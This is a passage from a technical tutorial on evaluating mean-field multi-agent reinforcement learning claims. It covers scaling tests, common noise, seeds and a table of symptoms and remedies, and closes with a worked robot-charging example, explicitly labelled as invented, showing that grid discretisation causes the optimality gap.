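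The next step is to freeze the learned policy, run it in teams of different sizes, such as 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 agents, and plot the gap against 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. Retraining for each size would mix the population error with the learning error. If the points lie on a straight line through zero, the gap is probably all population error. If the line meets the vertical axis above zero, that height estimates the loss that more agents won't remove. In linear-quadratic teams, the population error can shrink like 1/n, and the points then curve toward zero.

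Bayraktar and Kara made a similar plot for the taxis. They compared a policy computed from the true model with two computed from learned models. The loss of all three fell roughly like 1/√n. One learned model used features that could represent the true costs and transitions exactly, and its policy did as well as the one from the true model. The other divided the possible distributions into six bins, and its policy's loss stayed slightly higher. They measured loss against the infinite-population optimum, so the plot doesn't show the exact gap to the best policy for each fleet.

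The next test is to remove what the agents share, by replacing the observed distribution with a predicted one and by training once without the common random signal for exploration. In the taxi simulations, the distribution tended to get stuck in a few regions without that signal. If replacing the observed distribution changes nothing, the prediction may be accurate, or the task may not need the distribution, as in the cybersecurity experiment, where the best rule was the same for every distribution.

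Common noise needs its own test, since a policy that looks optimal without it can still have an optimality gap that adding agents won't close. It also helps to train with one probability of a shock and test with another. *Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* develops a learning method for cases where the assumed probabilities may be wrong.

Change the initial distribution without telling the agents, and let the run continue for long enough to see whether the error dies out.

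The last check is to repeat the training with different random seeds and report every run, because an average can hide a few runs that ended at a poor equilibrium. If three runs out of three succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. With 25 successes out of 25, the limit falls to 11%. The check should also vary the initial policies, since all seeds can fail in the same way. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2026) reports that independent policy gradient methods converge to suboptimal policies when each agent's own gradient points away from the best joint policy.

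Checking that no agent can improve by changing its policy alone isn't enough. Sanjari and colleagues point out that in teams, such policies are often only locally optimal.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every run levels off at the same high cost, and agents in the same state always move together | Deterministic common rule | Let agents randomise independently, or assign roles |
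| Runs level off at several different costs | Several equilibria | Try more initial policies, let agents change policies jointly, keep the best run |
| The gap stops shrinking as n grows | Coarse grid, poor features or unfinished training | Train for twice as long; if nothing changes, refine the grid or add features |
| The gap grows with n for a fixed amount of training | Too little variation in the distribution, or rewards too noisy to show one agent's effect | Use a common exploration signal, more data or a critic that sees other agents' states |
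| The policy works with the observed distribution but not with the predicted one | Common noise, wrong starting distribution or wrong model | Broadcast the distribution or the common signal |
| Performance is good at first and worsens during a long run | Prediction errors that grow | Broadcast a correction at intervals, or use a rule that stabilises the average |
| Parts of the team follow different plans | Tied policies or different samples | Announce one policy or one sample |
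| The learned policy beats the "optimum" | Benchmark for another team size or policy class, or chance | Recompute the benchmark and run more evaluations |

### The procedure applied to one claim

Suppose a paper claims that its method converges to the optimal policy for large robot teams. (The claim is invented, and the calculations are the author's own.) At each step, every robot is either working or charging and freely chooses which to do at the next step. The penalty is the distance between the share of robots charging and a 30% target. All robots start out working, and the discount factor is 0.9.

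The robots share no information and all charge with the same probability. Q-learning on an infinite population chooses this probability from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For n robots, the theorem bounds the gap to the optimum by 40/√n + 9h, where h = 0.125 is the largest distance from any probability to this grid. In the experiment, 10,000 robots reach a total cost of 0.75, while an older method reaches 1.2. The learning curve is flat for the last 3,000 of 5,000 updates, and three seeds give the same result.

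The full-sharing optimum is 0.30, because the team can't avoid a cost of 0.3 at the start but can then keep exactly 3,000 robots charging. This leaves a gap of 0.45. None of this gap comes from missing information, since robots 1 to 3,000 could agree in advance to charge at every step. Requiring all robots to follow a common rule adds 0.03, because the share charging fluctuates slightly around the target when each robot charges with probability 0.3. This rule is also the best one for an infinite population, and the additional loss from having a finite population is negligible. The remaining 0.42 comes from the grid, which forces the robots to use 0.25 instead of 0.3. Learning has finished, because 0.25 is the best probability available on the grid.

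With these numbers, the theorem's bound is 0.4 + 1.125 ≈ 1.53. The bound is informative because the worst possible gap is 6.3, and the experiment is consistent with it. The claim leaves out the second term, 1.125, which doesn't depend on n. Running the learned rule in teams of different sizes shows the problem, and a finer grid confirms the cause.

| Robots | Gap with steps of 0.25 | Gap with steps of 0.05 |
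|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

In the first column, the gap levels off at 0.45. In the second, it is almost exactly 3.3/√n and goes to zero.

The robots have no shared signal to remove. A different start affects only the first step, because a robot's choice doesn't depend on its current state. Common noise is more serious. Suppose sunny and cloudy steps are equally likely, the target is 0.5 on sunny steps and 0.1 on cloudy ones, and a team with full sharing knows the weather before it chooses. A robot that doesn't know the weather has to use the same probability for both. Any value between 0.1 and 0.5 misses the target by 0.2 on average, so the gap is 1.8 for any large team.

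The evaluation must also switch exploration off. If each robot still chose at random 10% of the time, its actual probability of charging would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275. That happens to be closer to the target, so the gap would fall to about 0.23.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the method finds the best probability on its grid. For 10,000 robots, that probability gives a cost of 0.75, although 0.30 is possible. With grid steps of 0.05, the same algorithm would reduce the cost to 0.33.
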